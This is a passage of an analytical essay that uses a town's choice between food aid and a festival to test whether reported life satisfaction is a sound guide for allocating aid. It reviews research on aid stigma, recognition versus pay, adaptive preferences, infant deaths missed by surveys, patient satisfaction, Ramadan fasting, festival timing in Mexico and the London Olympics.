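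Real people do refuse aid for this reason. In a comment on FinDev Gateway's *Beyond "The Poor"* (2024), a Kenyan reader, Wanja Muchangi, remembers turning down donated shoes as a child because the organization called them help for the poor. Muchangi lived in a slum but didn't think the description fitted. It is less clear how common such refusals are. *Stigma and Takeup of Labor Market Assistance* (2021) found that stigma reduced average take-up in only one of three experiments on help for jobseekers in Egypt. A figure of 200 in 1,000 is therefore a guess that the town should test, perhaps by starting delivery in one district. It should compare delivery with an equally convenient public service, since some people may stay away from the square because it is a long walk.

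Replacing the packages with cash would give people a choice, but it may not always be more dignified. In *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki found in experiments with 3,110 food-insecure people in Kenya and the United States that money felt more like a market transaction than food did.

### How an agency describes its aid

Changing the wording of aid costs even less than changing its delivery. The psychologist Catherine Thomas and colleagues gave 565 people in low-income parts of Nairobi a sum worth two days' wages and described the donor in one of three ways. According to Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020), one group heard about reducing poverty and meeting the basic needs of the poor, another about personal goals and financial independence, and a third about supporting others and helping the community grow. Everyone then chose from six videos,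 two teaching business skills and four for entertainment.

People who heard the community message were significantly more likely to choose the business videos, and felt less stigma about accepting the money. The message about personal goals had no significant effect on either. Thomas suggests the community message suited a place where people's fortunes depend heavily on their neighbours'. In a separate survey of about 1,400 potential donors, the wording did not change how much they would give, so an agency probably doesn't have to choose between respecting recipients and raising money. Even so, FinDev Gateway calculates that 97% of the 30 largest cash programmes in Africa describe recipients by what they lack.

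Picking a video is very different from earning more or eating better. The trial also had no group that received the money without a message, so it can't show whether the message about poverty did harm or the message about community did good.

*How Culturally Wise Psychological Interventions Help Reduce Poverty* (Thomas, Premand and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial in rural Niger that measured food directly. The trial included 2,628 women in a programme that offered monthly cash and business training. Before the training began, some watched a four-minute video about a woman, Amina, who builds a business by consulting her elders, making decisions with her husband and sharing what she knows. They then spent 20 minutes discussing how their own goals could help their families and village. Others watched a version in which Amina succeeds through personal drive and competition, and a comparison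 group had no extra session.

A year later, food security was 0.11 standard deviations higher among women who had seen the community-minded version than in the comparison group. That gain is small, but large for something that took less than half an hour. The gain from the competitive version was 0.07, which could have been due to chance. The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Fighting Poverty May Require Cultural Wisdom, Not Just Cash* (2025) credits the community-minded approach with greater economic progress than the individualist one. The trial doesn't establish that, because the difference between the two versions' effects was not statistically significant.

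Politeness alone may have no measurable effect. *A dignity framework for respectful development* describes an experiment in which small acts of respect by an aid organization in Kenya did not improve recipients' well-being, confidence in their abilities or altruism. The researchers suspect that such gestures are too superficial. They also found that American donors would not compensate charities for the cost of treating people with more dignity, although charity staff said they would take a pay cut or serve fewer people to do so.

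Campaigns against stigma can also backfire. Yang, Allen and colleagues (2022) found that a common community programme in Mozambique, meant to increase HIV testing by improving knowledge and reducing stigma, substantially lowered testing rates.

These disappointing results count against the claim that respect helps people meet other needs, but not against IDinsight's view that everyone is entitled to respect, because that view doesn't depend on respect's effects.

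### Awards that raise output

Morale can also help meet needs by getting more work out of the people who provide food and health care. In Kosfeld and Neckermann's *Getting More Work for Nothing?* (2011), students worked on a database project for an international charity, and some could win a congratulatory card for the best performance. The card had no cash value, but students who could win it performed about 12% better than the rest.

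The largest effect comes from a trial that served a material need. A public health organization in Lusaka, Zambia, recruited hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms and talk to customers about HIV. In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) randomly assigned neighbourhoods to four schemes and followed for a year the 771 stylists who came to the training. Some worked as volunteers, some kept 10% of the retail price of each pack they sold, and some kept 90%. The rest received a poster of a thermometer, which the organization stamped with a star for each pack sold to record their contribution to the community's health.

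After their starter stock, volunteers bought an average of about 7 packs to sell, and stylists in the star scheme bought 7.7 more than volunteers did. Neither cash margin had a clear effect on average. The table shows the researchers' estimates of what would have happened if all 771 stylists had worked under the same scheme. Health benefits are in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each representing a year of healthy life saved.

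| Scheme | Condoms sold | DALYs saved | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10,686 | 53 | $2,078 |
| 10% margin | 11,938 | 60 | $1,861 |
| 90% margin | 12,504 | 62 | $1,785 |
| Stars | 22,496 | 112 | $1,003 |

Each scheme would have cost roughly $110,000 in total, so the stars about doubled the health benefits for the same money. Otherwise identical posters showing only the average sales in the area had no effect, which suggests the stars did not work as advertising. Novelty doesn't explain the result either, since the stars raised sales in nearly every month of the year. The organization also promised a ceremony for anyone who sold more than 216 packs, but only one stylist did.

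The stars had more than twice as much effect on stylists who already cared about the cause as on other stylists, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*. An allocator should not expect the same result from workers who think their task is pointless.

### When awards backfire

People also learn from an award how they compare with others, and this can change their behaviour in either direction. For *Employee Recognition and Performance* (2013), Bradler, Dur and colleagues hired 363 people for three hours of data entry in groups of eight. After two hours, they gave out thank-you cards signed by the head of the institute in some groups, either to everyone, to the best three workers or to the best one. Performance rose most when only the best workers got a card, and the improvement came mainly from those who did not get one. They seem to have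 worked harder because they learned they were behind. The winners' improvement was not statistically significant.

*The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards* (Robinson, Gallus and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite effect on winners. In a trial with 15,329 American school students, the researchers promised some students an award for perfect attendance in a coming month and surprised others with one for a past month. The promised award made no difference on average, but students who received the surprise award missed more school afterwards. The researchers think these students concluded that they had been attending more than their classmates, and more than the school expected.

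Repeating an award can also weaken its effect. *Awards at Work* (Neckermann, Cueni and Frey, 2012) found that winning an award improved employees' later work, even on tasks the award didn't cover, but that the improvement was much larger after a first award than after further ones.

### Praise in place of pay

One objection is that an employer who learns these results will hand out stars instead of wages or supplies. The experiments include cases where praise and money are complements, each working better alongside the other, and cases where they are substitutes, each adding less when the other is present.

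Bradler and Neckermann (2016), in *The Magic of the Personal Touch*, hired more than 380 people for a data-entry job at a fixed 25 euros and gave some of them a surprise gift partway through. An extra 5 euros raised performance by about as much as a thank-you card did. Giving both together did not raise it unless the banknote was folded into a bow tie and attached to the card, in which case the gain was about double that from either gift alone. They think that cash implies a business relationship and thanks a personal one, and that visible effort makes the combination acceptable. In a second experiment, they posted a short survey to 1,570 people. Adding a thank-you card to a 1-euro coin increased replies only if the card had a hand-drawn flower.

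Other studies they review also had mixed results. Lourenço found that money and awards each improved the work of sales representatives, but that the two together did no better than one alone. Kvaløy and colleagues found that performance pay reduced output unless a motivational talk came with it. In Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017), money worked equally well whether or not workers saw their job as meaningful, while recognition had less effect on those who did. The result for recognition fits poorly with the Zambian finding that stars worked best for the most committed stylists, so the effect may depend on the job or on the form of recognition.

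None of these results shows that praise can replace a wage. The data-entry workers received their 25 euros whatever happened, and the Zambian stylists lived on what they earned from cutting hair. The money on offer for condoms was also so small that even the best sellers on the 90% margin made only about 3.5% of their annual earnings from it. Ashraf and colleagues expect that large enough payments would work better than stars, and they found that the cash margins raised sales among the poorest stylists. Praise is therefore probably least able to replace money for the people who need money most. It also can't replace supplies, since stylists can't sell condoms they don't have.

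If a card improves performance as much as 5 euros does, an allocator scored only on output could still wrongly conclude from the data-entry job that it should give the card and keep the money. The output would be the same, but each worker would be 5 euros poorer, and the score would not include that loss.

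## Whether reported satisfaction tracks met needs

The town's festival beat food partly because a month's food counted for only 1.0 points of satisfaction. Whether that figure is fair depends on how fully people's answers reflect what hunger, illness and homelessness do to them.

### Evidence that the two move together

The broadest evidence comes from *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), by the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener. It uses Gallup surveys of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, which covered food and shelter, safety, friendship, respect, skill and control over one's own time. People across the world who met more of these needs reported higher well-being. Food and shelter correlated most strongly with how people rated their lives overall, while friendship and respect correlated more with enjoyment the day before. An allocator scored on yesterday's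 enjoyment would therefore probably give food less weight than one scored on life satisfaction.

Diener told the Illinois News Bureau that people can report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic needs are not fully met, and that a person's life satisfaction depends substantially on their fellow citizens' quality of life. If so, feeding the hungry may raise the satisfaction of residents who already have enough. The festival's advantage in the town would disappear if each of those 9,000 people gained about 0.08 points from seeing the last 300 fed.

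Surveys like these can't show that meeting a need raises satisfaction, since cheerful people may also find it easier to get jobs and friends. Studies of cash transfers are better evidence because many of them are randomized trials. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022), which covers 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries, found that cash raised recipients' subjective well-being by 0.13 standard deviations after two years on average, and their mental health by 0.07. Larger transfers had larger effects, as one would expect if survey answers reflect material conditions. Romero and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in low- and middle-income countries, 0.115, and a smaller one in rich countries, 0.067, though they attribute part of the difference to the kinds of programme being compared.

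On a 0 to 10 scale, 0.13 standard deviations is roughly a quarter of a point. A survey of 500 recipients and 500 similar people who received no cash would have a margin of error of about the same size. Satisfaction does respond when poor people's circumstances improve, but one town's survey could easily miss the change.

### Contentment with little

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained one way people can be satisfied while their needs go unmet. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person wants less because she can't get more, without noticing that this is why. If only wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to be content with what they have. He also distinguished adaptation from learning. A villager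 who has never cared about school but enrols the week one opens had probably adapted to not having one. If she attends for a year and still prefers farming, her preference reflects what she has learned about herself.

Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987). People who have been deprived for a long time can't carry on if they grieve about it every day, so they learn to take pleasure in small things and to hope only for what seems possible. Their reported satisfaction then reflects their low hopes as well as their condition. Sen concluded that judging policies by pleasure or desire understates the worst and longest-lasting deprivation.

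Suppose food would once have raised a hungry woman's reported satisfaction from 3 to 7, but she has got used to hunger and it would now raise it only from 6 to 7. The smaller gain would mislead an allocator that seeks the largest gains in satisfaction, though her answer of 6 alone would not. An allocator that gives priority to people with low scores, as the proposal to reduce "happiness poverty" would, might pass her over altogether because she answers 6.

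Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows in Bengal were usually more deprived. This evidence concerns health rather than satisfaction and comes from a single place. By contrast, in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, Subramanian and colleagues (2009) found in national surveys in India that people with less money and education generally reported worse health.

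Interviews in Calcutta also only partly support Sen's argument. For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener spoke to 83 slum residents, sex workers and people living on the pavement. The interviewees were still aware of their poverty and, on average, slightly dissatisfied with life as a whole and less satisfied than a group of students. But they were positive about particular things, such as their families.

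An allocator can also err by discounting every contented answer from a disadvantaged person, because it would then be ignoring the people it is supposed to help. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that dismissing disabled people's contentment as adaptation begs the question. One would first have to show that disability makes a life worse, and disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence about that.

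### How far people get used to things

Feelings can also recover after a change in circumstances even if a person's wants stay the same, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978) did much to make the idea well known. For the study, Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than a comparison group. The accident victims were clearly less happy than that group, though happier than many would expect. People often wrongly cite the study as showing that the victims recovered completely too.

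Later research followed the same people for years and found that adaptation varies a great deal:

| Change | Main finding | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Falling into poverty | Almost no recovery for as long as the poverty lasts | Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), Germany |
| Losing a job | Unemployed men stay well below their earlier satisfaction | Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), Germany |
| Becoming disabled | Recovery of about half the loss for moderate disability and 30% for severe | Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), Britain |
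| Getting a better house | About 60% of the gain gone after a further eight months | Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018), Latin America |

The German results on poverty count against assuming that poor people are used to it. But Clark and colleagues, who tracked almost 54,000 people, compared people's answers before and after they became poor. They could not do this for people born poor, who are closer to those Sen had in mind. A satisfaction metric is therefore probably better at detecting harm to a family that lost its income last year than to one that has never had enough.

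In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani and colleagues studied a randomized programme that gave simple new houses to very poor families in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The families' satisfaction rose substantially, then fell most of the way back while they still had the houses. An allocator that surveyed them at the later date would have undervalued the houses if shelter was what mattered, but that survey would have been the right one to use if, as Layard believes, what matters is how people feel.

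### People who give no answer

Adaptation can at most make a person's answer less informative about their needs, but surveys don't reach many of the people in greatest need. Roy Carr-Hill points out in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (2013) that, by design, household surveys in poor countries exclude homeless people, nomads and anyone in an institution, and that in practice they also miss many people in slums and dangerous areas. He estimated that surveys miss about 250 million people worldwide.

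Well-being surveys also usually leave out children. Suppose 400 of the town's 1,000 hungry residents are under 16 and the survey covers only adults. The allocator pays $30,000 for the festival and $60,000 to feed the 600 hungry adults. It has no reason to spend the remaining $10,000 on the children, because feeding them would not raise its score. In reality, the children's hunger would presumably make their parents miserable, so the score would reflect some of the harm, but only through the parents' answers.

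Deaths can even raise the average score. If the hungry answer 3 and everyone else answers 7, the town's average is 6.6. If 100 hungry people died and grief didn't change the survivors' answers, the average would rise to 6.64. An allocator scored on the total instead would lose points, but only 3 for each of these deaths.

### Cash and infant deaths in Kenya

A large trial in western Kenya shows how much surveys can miss when they cover only the living. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) studied a programme in which the charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. The money came in three payments over eight months and equalled about 75% of such a household's annual spending. The study covered 653 villages, some randomly selected to receive the cash. The researchers also varied how many neighbouring villages received it,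 because money spent in one village can help people in the next.

In 2023, researchers asked families about every birth since 2011 and whether the child had survived, collecting records of 101,405 births. Among recipient households, infant mortality fell by 19.5 deaths per 1,000 births, or 48%, during the years of the programme. Deaths before the age of five fell by 45%.

The effect depended heavily on timing. There were 39.7 fewer deaths per 1,000 when a family was receiving money in the month of the birth, but essentially no reduction when the payments had ended before the pregnancy began. Women in the last three months of pregnancy or the first three after birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. The money may also have affected who chose to have children, but that can't explain the main result, because the reduction was largest among women who were already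 pregnant when they learned they would receive it.

A satisfaction survey would pick up little of this benefit. Suppose each infant death lowers each parent's satisfaction by 3 points for a year. Among 1,000 families with a birth, preventing 19.5 deaths then adds 117 WELLBYs, or about 0.06 points per parent. If only one recipient family in three had a birth, the average over all recipients is 0.02 points, far too small for most surveys to detect. If each child saved lives for 60 years at a satisfaction of 5, and 0 is treated as no better than not being alive, preventing those deaths adds another 5,850 WELLBYs, so the survey would miss about 98% of the benefit.

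An allocator guided by reported satisfaction would also have little reason to time payments well. Parents would probably be about as pleased to receive $1,000 a year before a pregnancy as to receive it at the birth, but many more children survive when the money arrives at the birth. Walker and colleagues estimate that giving cash to women in the last three months of pregnancy would prevent deaths about as cheaply as several health programmes that the World Health Organization recommends.

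Other common measures would also have missed the improvement in survival. The cash had no significant effect on self-reported health among adult recipients as a whole, and survival improved most in the households with the smallest predicted gains in consumption, perhaps because they spent the money on rest and medical care instead of investing it. The researchers learned about the deaths by asking relatives directly. A town could add a similar question to its satisfaction survey, though it would also have to decide to count the answers.

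### Satisfied patients

In medicine, researchers can test whether people recognize when their needs have been met, because they can compare patients' ratings of their care with what happens to them afterwards. The most alarming result comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used a national American survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Patients rated their care overall and said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them.

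Fenton and colleagues found that the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. Among the 36,428 people whose survival they could track, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying over about four years on average. They adjusted for differences in age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care. They suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments they don't need, some of which do harm.

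They acknowledged that the satisfied patients might simply have been different in ways the survey didn't record. Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, pressed this objection. Sicker people may need more explanation, and doctors may spend longer with them. Hays also thought the effect was implausibly large, since it implied that a good experience with a doctor was more dangerous than a major chronic disease. (Hays had helped to develop the patient survey that Fenton and colleagues used.)

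Hays and others reanalysed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2014). They separated deaths that good medical care could have prevented from those it could not, such as deaths from advanced pancreatic cancer. The link between satisfaction and mortality was statistically significant only for deaths that care could not have prevented, as one would expect if dying patients get more attention from their doctors. Of the individual questions they tested, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly linked to mortality, which also fits that explanation.

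The reanalysis is less decisive than it sounds. Hays's slides show nearly the same increase in risk for deaths that care could not prevent (26%) and deaths that it could (23%). The second figure was not significant largely because only about a fifth of the deaths were preventable by care. Still, more than half of the patients moved to a different satisfaction group within a year, and those in the most satisfied group both times did not have a significantly higher risk than those in the least satisfied group both times. The original result is therefore weak evidence that satisfying patients increases their risk of death.

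Comparisons between hospitals mostly find that those with more satisfied patients also provide better care. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2017) used ambulance assignments to account for some hospitals receiving sicker patients. Ambulance companies tend to take people to different hospitals, so a patient's hospital depends partly on which company answers the call. Going to a hospital that scored two standard deviations higher on a combined quality measure reduced deaths and readmissions by roughly 15%. In The Incidental Economist's *Finding the signal in the noise of hospital quality metrics*, Doyle lists patient satisfaction among the measures that gave useful information about outcomes.

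Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, compared 1,390 American hospitals. Those with the top safety grade averaged a patient rating of 3.3 out of 5, and those with a D averaged 2.2. The study can't show that one causes the other, or that the more satisfied patients within a hospital got safer care.

The last point may explain much of the disagreement. A hospital that explains medicines clearly and answers calls promptly is probably also well run in ways patients can't observe, so its average rating is informative. But an individual patient is poorly placed to judge whether she needed the scan she asked for. An allocator could reasonably use ratings to find a badly run clinic, but not to decide which treatments it should provide.

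### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

People also care about things other than their own satisfaction. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this by giving 2,699 Americans pairs of hypothetical options, such as a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. Participants said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied.

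People's answers about which option would make them happier and which they would choose agreed 83% of the time, and predicted well-being was by far the best single predictor of choice. The disagreements followed a pattern. Among students, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the better-paid job, while only 1% said the opposite. When students compared following their interests with a more practical career, 35% would take the practical career despite expecting to be less happy. For a choice between an apple and an orange, where only enjoyment was at stake, just 5% gave conflicting answers, in no particular direction.

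Beyond people's own predicted happiness, the factors that best explained their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status. A satisfaction metric counts these factors only to the extent that they affect how satisfied the person feels. If a father gives up a job he enjoys so that his children can live near their grandmother, his own score falls, and his choice counts as a loss unless his family's scores rise by more than his falls.

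These results give only mixed support for the expectation that a satisfaction metric would undervalue symbolic goods in particular. In all seven scenarios with a financial trade-off, people gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness, even when the alternative was a career that would leave a legacy. In a sample recruited in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 14% thought the legacy would make them happier but would take the money, while 2% said the reverse. If hungry people think the same way, a satisfaction metric would give cash, and probably food, less weight than they do when choosing.

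These choices were hypothetical, but the same researchers found similar gaps in a real one. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of training posts. Features such as prestige had different weights in the students' rankings than in their predictions of well-being. Answers about life satisfaction were closer to the real choices than answers about happy feelings, which is a reason for an allocator to prefer questions about life satisfaction.

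Someone who favours reported well-being can reply that the students were mistaken, and that people overvalue money and prestige because these are easy to compare. The surveys can't settle this, but they do rule out the simpler explanation that people wrongly expected the better-paid job to make them happier, because many who chose it said they expected to be less happy in it.

### Which needs the score picks up

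A life-satisfaction score is a reasonable guide to whether surveyed adults have recently lost a job, an income or a home. It is less reliable for needs people have lived with since birth, improvements they now take for granted, and treatment whose quality they can't judge. It largely misses the needs of infants and others outside the survey, and the benefit of staying alive.

Counting the missing deaths may not reverse the town's decision. The festival budget is ahead by 700 points for a month, or 58 WELLBYs. On the earlier assumptions, one infant's life is worth 300 WELLBYs, so food would win only if leaving 300 people hungry caused about one infant death every five months. If those 300 people have nine babies a year and food saves as many infants per birth as cash did in Kenya, food would prevent about one death every six years.

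An allocator that counted deaths could prevent most of them and still hold the festival by giving the 700 packages it still buys to pregnant women, infants and the sick first. The 300 people left without food would be those least likely to die of hunger. Unless hunger in the town were deadly even to healthy adults, adding deaths to the score would change which people went hungry more than it changed the number of hungry people.

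## What festivals and spectacles do to well-being, output and protest

The calculation for the town also includes a guess that the festival lifts all 10,000 residents by 0.1 points for a month. Researchers can rarely test such guesses by assigning festivals at random, so their best evidence comes from chance differences in calendars and Olympic bidding, which gave some places more ceremony than others for reasons unrelated to how people there were doing.

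### Longer fasts, slower growth and happier people

During the month of Ramadan, Muslims who are able to fast take no food or drink between dawn and sunset. The Islamic year follows the moon and is 10 or 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan moves through all the seasons in about 33 years. The length of the daily fast changes more over this cycle far from the equator, where day length varies more with the seasons.

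Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott, in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?*, treated this variation as a natural experiment. Turks fast for longer each day than Bangladeshis, who live nearer the equator, when Ramadan falls in the northern summer, and for less time when it falls in winter. The gap reaches 1.4 hours a day. Latitude and the lunar calendar determine the gap, and neither is affected by a country's growth or happiness, so if growth and happiness rise and fall with the gap, fasting is the likely cause.

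A study of Ramadan fasting compared 29 countries whose populations are at least 75% Muslim, from 1950 to 2011, allowing for each country's usual growth rate and for anything that affected all countries in the same year. Longer fasts slowed growth. Other things being equal, output per worker grows just over one percentage point a year more slowly in Turkey than in Bangladesh when Ramadan falls in midsummer, when Turkey's fasts are longer. The reverse happens in midwinter, and the two effects cancel out as Ramadan moves through the seasons. In countries with few Muslims, the hours of daylight during Ramadan made no difference to growth.

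By contrast, in surveys of about 70,000 Muslims around the world, people reported being happier and more satisfied with their lives after a Ramadan with long fasts. When Ramadan falls in midsummer, the longer fast makes Turkish Muslims about 5 percentage points more likely to call themselves happy. Hardly any of these interviews took place during Ramadan, so a holiday mood can't explain the result. An allocator would therefore favor a longer fast if it were scored on satisfaction, but not if it were scored on output.

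The effect on satisfaction is large enough to raise some doubt. These estimates imply that lengthening the daily fast by 10%, or a little over an hour, raises life satisfaction by nearly 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, and that the gain lasts after the month ends. That is almost as large as the 0.7-point drop that British figures associate with losing a job.

Later evidence supports part of the result. In *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Religious Fasting and Well-Being*, Moon, Barlev and colleagues studied 15 years of Google searches for sadness, stress, apathy, depression and antidepressants in 16 Muslim-majority countries. These topics made up a smaller share of all searches from two weeks before Ramadan until a week after it. By the second week after Ramadan, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Longer fasts had no significant extra effect, although the estimate was in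 the direction that Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott would expect. Search shares are an awkward measure, because the share for sadness would fall if people looked up more recipes and prayer times.

Moon and colleagues found no similar benefit in Israel in weeks containing Yom Kippur, and slightly lower well-being in Utah in weeks that began with a monthly Mormon fast. These results are weak evidence because weekly data are a crude way to study a one-day fast. Ramadan probably lifts people's spirits, but it is less certain that an extra hour of fasting lifts them further or that the gain lasts for months.

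### Why a costly practice can please people

Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott explain their result with the idea of a club good, which only a group's members can share. A communal prayer or an evening meal is worth more to each person when the others take part wholeheartedly. Half-hearted members enjoy the occasion without adding much to it. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that a demanding rule can help by driving away half-hearted members and leading those who remain to put in more effort.

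The survey data fit this account fairly well. After longer fasts, fewer Muslims were active in religious organizations and more were active in other organizations. People whose backgrounds predicted weak religious commitment became less likely to attend a mosque monthly, while the most committed went more often. Well-being rose in both groups, perhaps because those who attended less found company that suited them better. But fewer people said that most others can be trusted.

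Some of the lost output seems to come from people choosing to work less because they value the time more. Manufacturing wages grew faster after long fasts, while employment seems to have grown more slowly, which is what economists expect when people offer less work. If fasting had only made workers less productive, wages should not have grown faster. People also became less likely to rate work above religion or leisure.

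An allocator can't supply this benefit by paying for a celebration. A religious community chose the practice, and its members make the sacrifice themselves. If the club explanation is right, the sacrifice works partly by driving away half-hearted members, which a free festival doesn't do. The Ramadan study is good evidence that people can be more satisfied with less when they give something up for a shared purpose, but it is poor evidence of how 300 residents would react if an allocator used their food budget for a festival.

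### Saints' days at planting time

Towns in Mexico celebrate the feast of a patron saint, often at great expense. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, local governments in the Valley of Mexico spent about three quarters of their yearly revenue on festivals. In one Oaxaca village in 1973, the households hosting the celebration spent enough on food to feed everyone there for 13.5 days.

Montero and Yang (2022), in *Religious Festivals and Economic Development*, asked whether the timing of these festivals matters. They compared 1,593 municipalities by whether the saint's day fell in the 30 days before the best time to plant maize or the 30 days after the best time to harvest it. Spanish colonizers had mostly picked saints for reasons unrelated to farming, such as a saint's resemblance to a local god or the date they arrived. Festivals are also about as common at planting and harvest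 as at other times, so towns don't seem to have avoided the clash. In case some towns had moved their celebrations or their planting, Montero and Yang used the Vatican's official dates and the ideal farming dates instead of the actual ones.

In 2010, household income was roughly 20% lower where the festival clashed with farm work, with a wide margin of error from about 5% to 30%. Maize revenue per hectare was about 7% lower, and the share of the workforce still in farming was nearly 3 percentage points higher. Festivals a month or more away from that work had no clear effect. The likely reason is that families were spending time and money on the celebration just when seed, fertilizer and field work would have brought the highest return. Montero and Yang estimate that these clashes have made the whole region's economy 4.2% smaller.

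Such a large gap can build up without anyone noticing. If annual growth is a tenth of a percentage point lower, income ends up about 20% lower after 200 years. A villager comparing this year's harvest with last year's could not see the difference, and a satisfaction survey taken after each fiesta would not detect it.

The towns with badly timed festivals also had some advantages. Residents were more religious, incomes were more equal, and people took part more in parents' associations and community groups, though not in political ones. The evidence on religion and group membership is thinner than that on income because it comes from only 131 municipalities. Montero and Yang leave open whether residents of these towns are worse off overall. They also can't tell whether a town would be richer with no festival, because nearly every town in the study has one.

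It is also unclear how freely people took part. Hosting brought prestige, but some households agreed only under heavy pressure from their neighbours. One anthropologist recorded that people chosen for such duties customarily complained that the office "robs me of time and money". Spending under such pressure is weaker evidence of a festival's worth to a family than a fast the family keeps willingly.

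The most useful finding for the town's allocator is that a festival can cost far more than its budget if it takes people away from urgent work. Montero and Yang think moving a saint's day is barely conceivable in practice, but a council should find it easier to keep its own founding-day festival from overlapping with the harvest.

### Sixteen days in London

The Olympics are closer to what an allocator might buy, since a government pays for them and residents mostly watch. In *Quantifying the Intangible Impact of the Olympics Using Subjective Well-Being Data*, Dolan, Kavetsos and colleagues (2019) considered the 2012 Games a good test because Paris, the favourite to host, lost to London by only 54 votes to 50. They interviewed about 26,000 people in London, Paris and Berlin in the summer of 2011, then interviewed as many of them as they could again in 2012 and 2013.

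During the Games, Londoners' life satisfaction rose by 0.21 points on the 0 to 10 scale relative to the other two cities. The gain was greatest around the opening and closing ceremonies. In the first days, the average answer in London rose from about 6.3 to about 7.3, without adjusting for changes elsewhere. Satisfaction fell quickly after the closing ceremony, and a year later the researchers found no clear difference between London and the other cities, though only 35% of the original participants were still answering by then.

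Some of the measured gain may reflect a drop in well-being in Paris. When the researchers compared against Berlin alone, their estimate for the whole summer fell by nearly half, which suggests that Parisians were disappointed not to be hosts. Richer households gained more than poorer ones. If the same is true of the festival in the example, the town's hungry residents would gain less than the 0.1 points assumed for everyone.

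Hosting seems to matter more than winning. British athletes won 65 medals, but Londoners were no more satisfied on the day after Britain won many of them. In a 2010 study of 12 European countries, Georgios Kavetsos and Stefan Szymanski also found that hosting a major football tournament raised people's satisfaction, while their national team's success had no statistically significant effect.

The Games cost the public about £9.3 billion. The researchers valued the benefit by calculating how much extra income would have raised satisfaction by the same amount. The table compares their figures with those obtained using the Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY. The last column shows what the figures would be if everyone in the United Kingdom had felt the same lift as Londoners.

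| Assumed lift | Londoners, valued by income | Londoners, valued in WELLBYs | Whole country, valued in WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 points for the 16 days of the Games | £2.2 billion | £1.0 billion | £7.6 billion |
| 0.14 points for the 73 days of the 2012 survey | £7.4 billion | £3.0 billion | £23.2 billion |

On any of these figures, the lift to Londoners alone was worth less than the Games cost. Dolan and colleagues think hosting was probably worthwhile if people elsewhere in the country felt at least half the lift that Londoners did. At the Treasury's price, that is true only if the lift lasted well beyond the Games. The survey didn't cover people in places like Leeds or Cardiff, so nobody knows how they felt.

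Later publications mostly repeat this finding. Kavetsos (2024), in *Is hosting the Olympics worth it?*, calls the boost short-lived. Mavridis and Senik (2024), in *Accueillir les jeux olympiques rend-il heureux ?*, used the London data, so their results are not evidence about Paris, which hosted the Games that year. Bodin, Rocha and Taks call the wider evidence on big sporting events and well-being ambiguous.

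London's lift of 0.21 points for 16 days averages 0.11 points over a month, almost exactly what the town's festival is supposed to achieve. The town pays $3 per resident for its festival, while the Games cost more than £1,100 per Londoner. Much of that money went on construction and security, which a festival in a square hardly needs, but such a festival may also excite people less than the Olympics did.

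The Games also lasted 16 days. If the town's festival lasts three days, raises everyone's satisfaction by as much as the Games did, and then wears off as fast, the average gain over a thirty-day month is 0.021 points. Food is the better choice when the gain is below 0.03. A one-point rise for a single day, like the jump at the opening ceremony, would average 0.033 over the month, making the festival slightly better than food. The figure of 0.1 for a whole month therefore seems too high.

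### Did the circus keep Rome quiet?

Juvenal blamed the Roman people for giving up politics for bread and circuses. In a popular modern reading, the emperors paid for grain and games so that the poor would not demand anything more.

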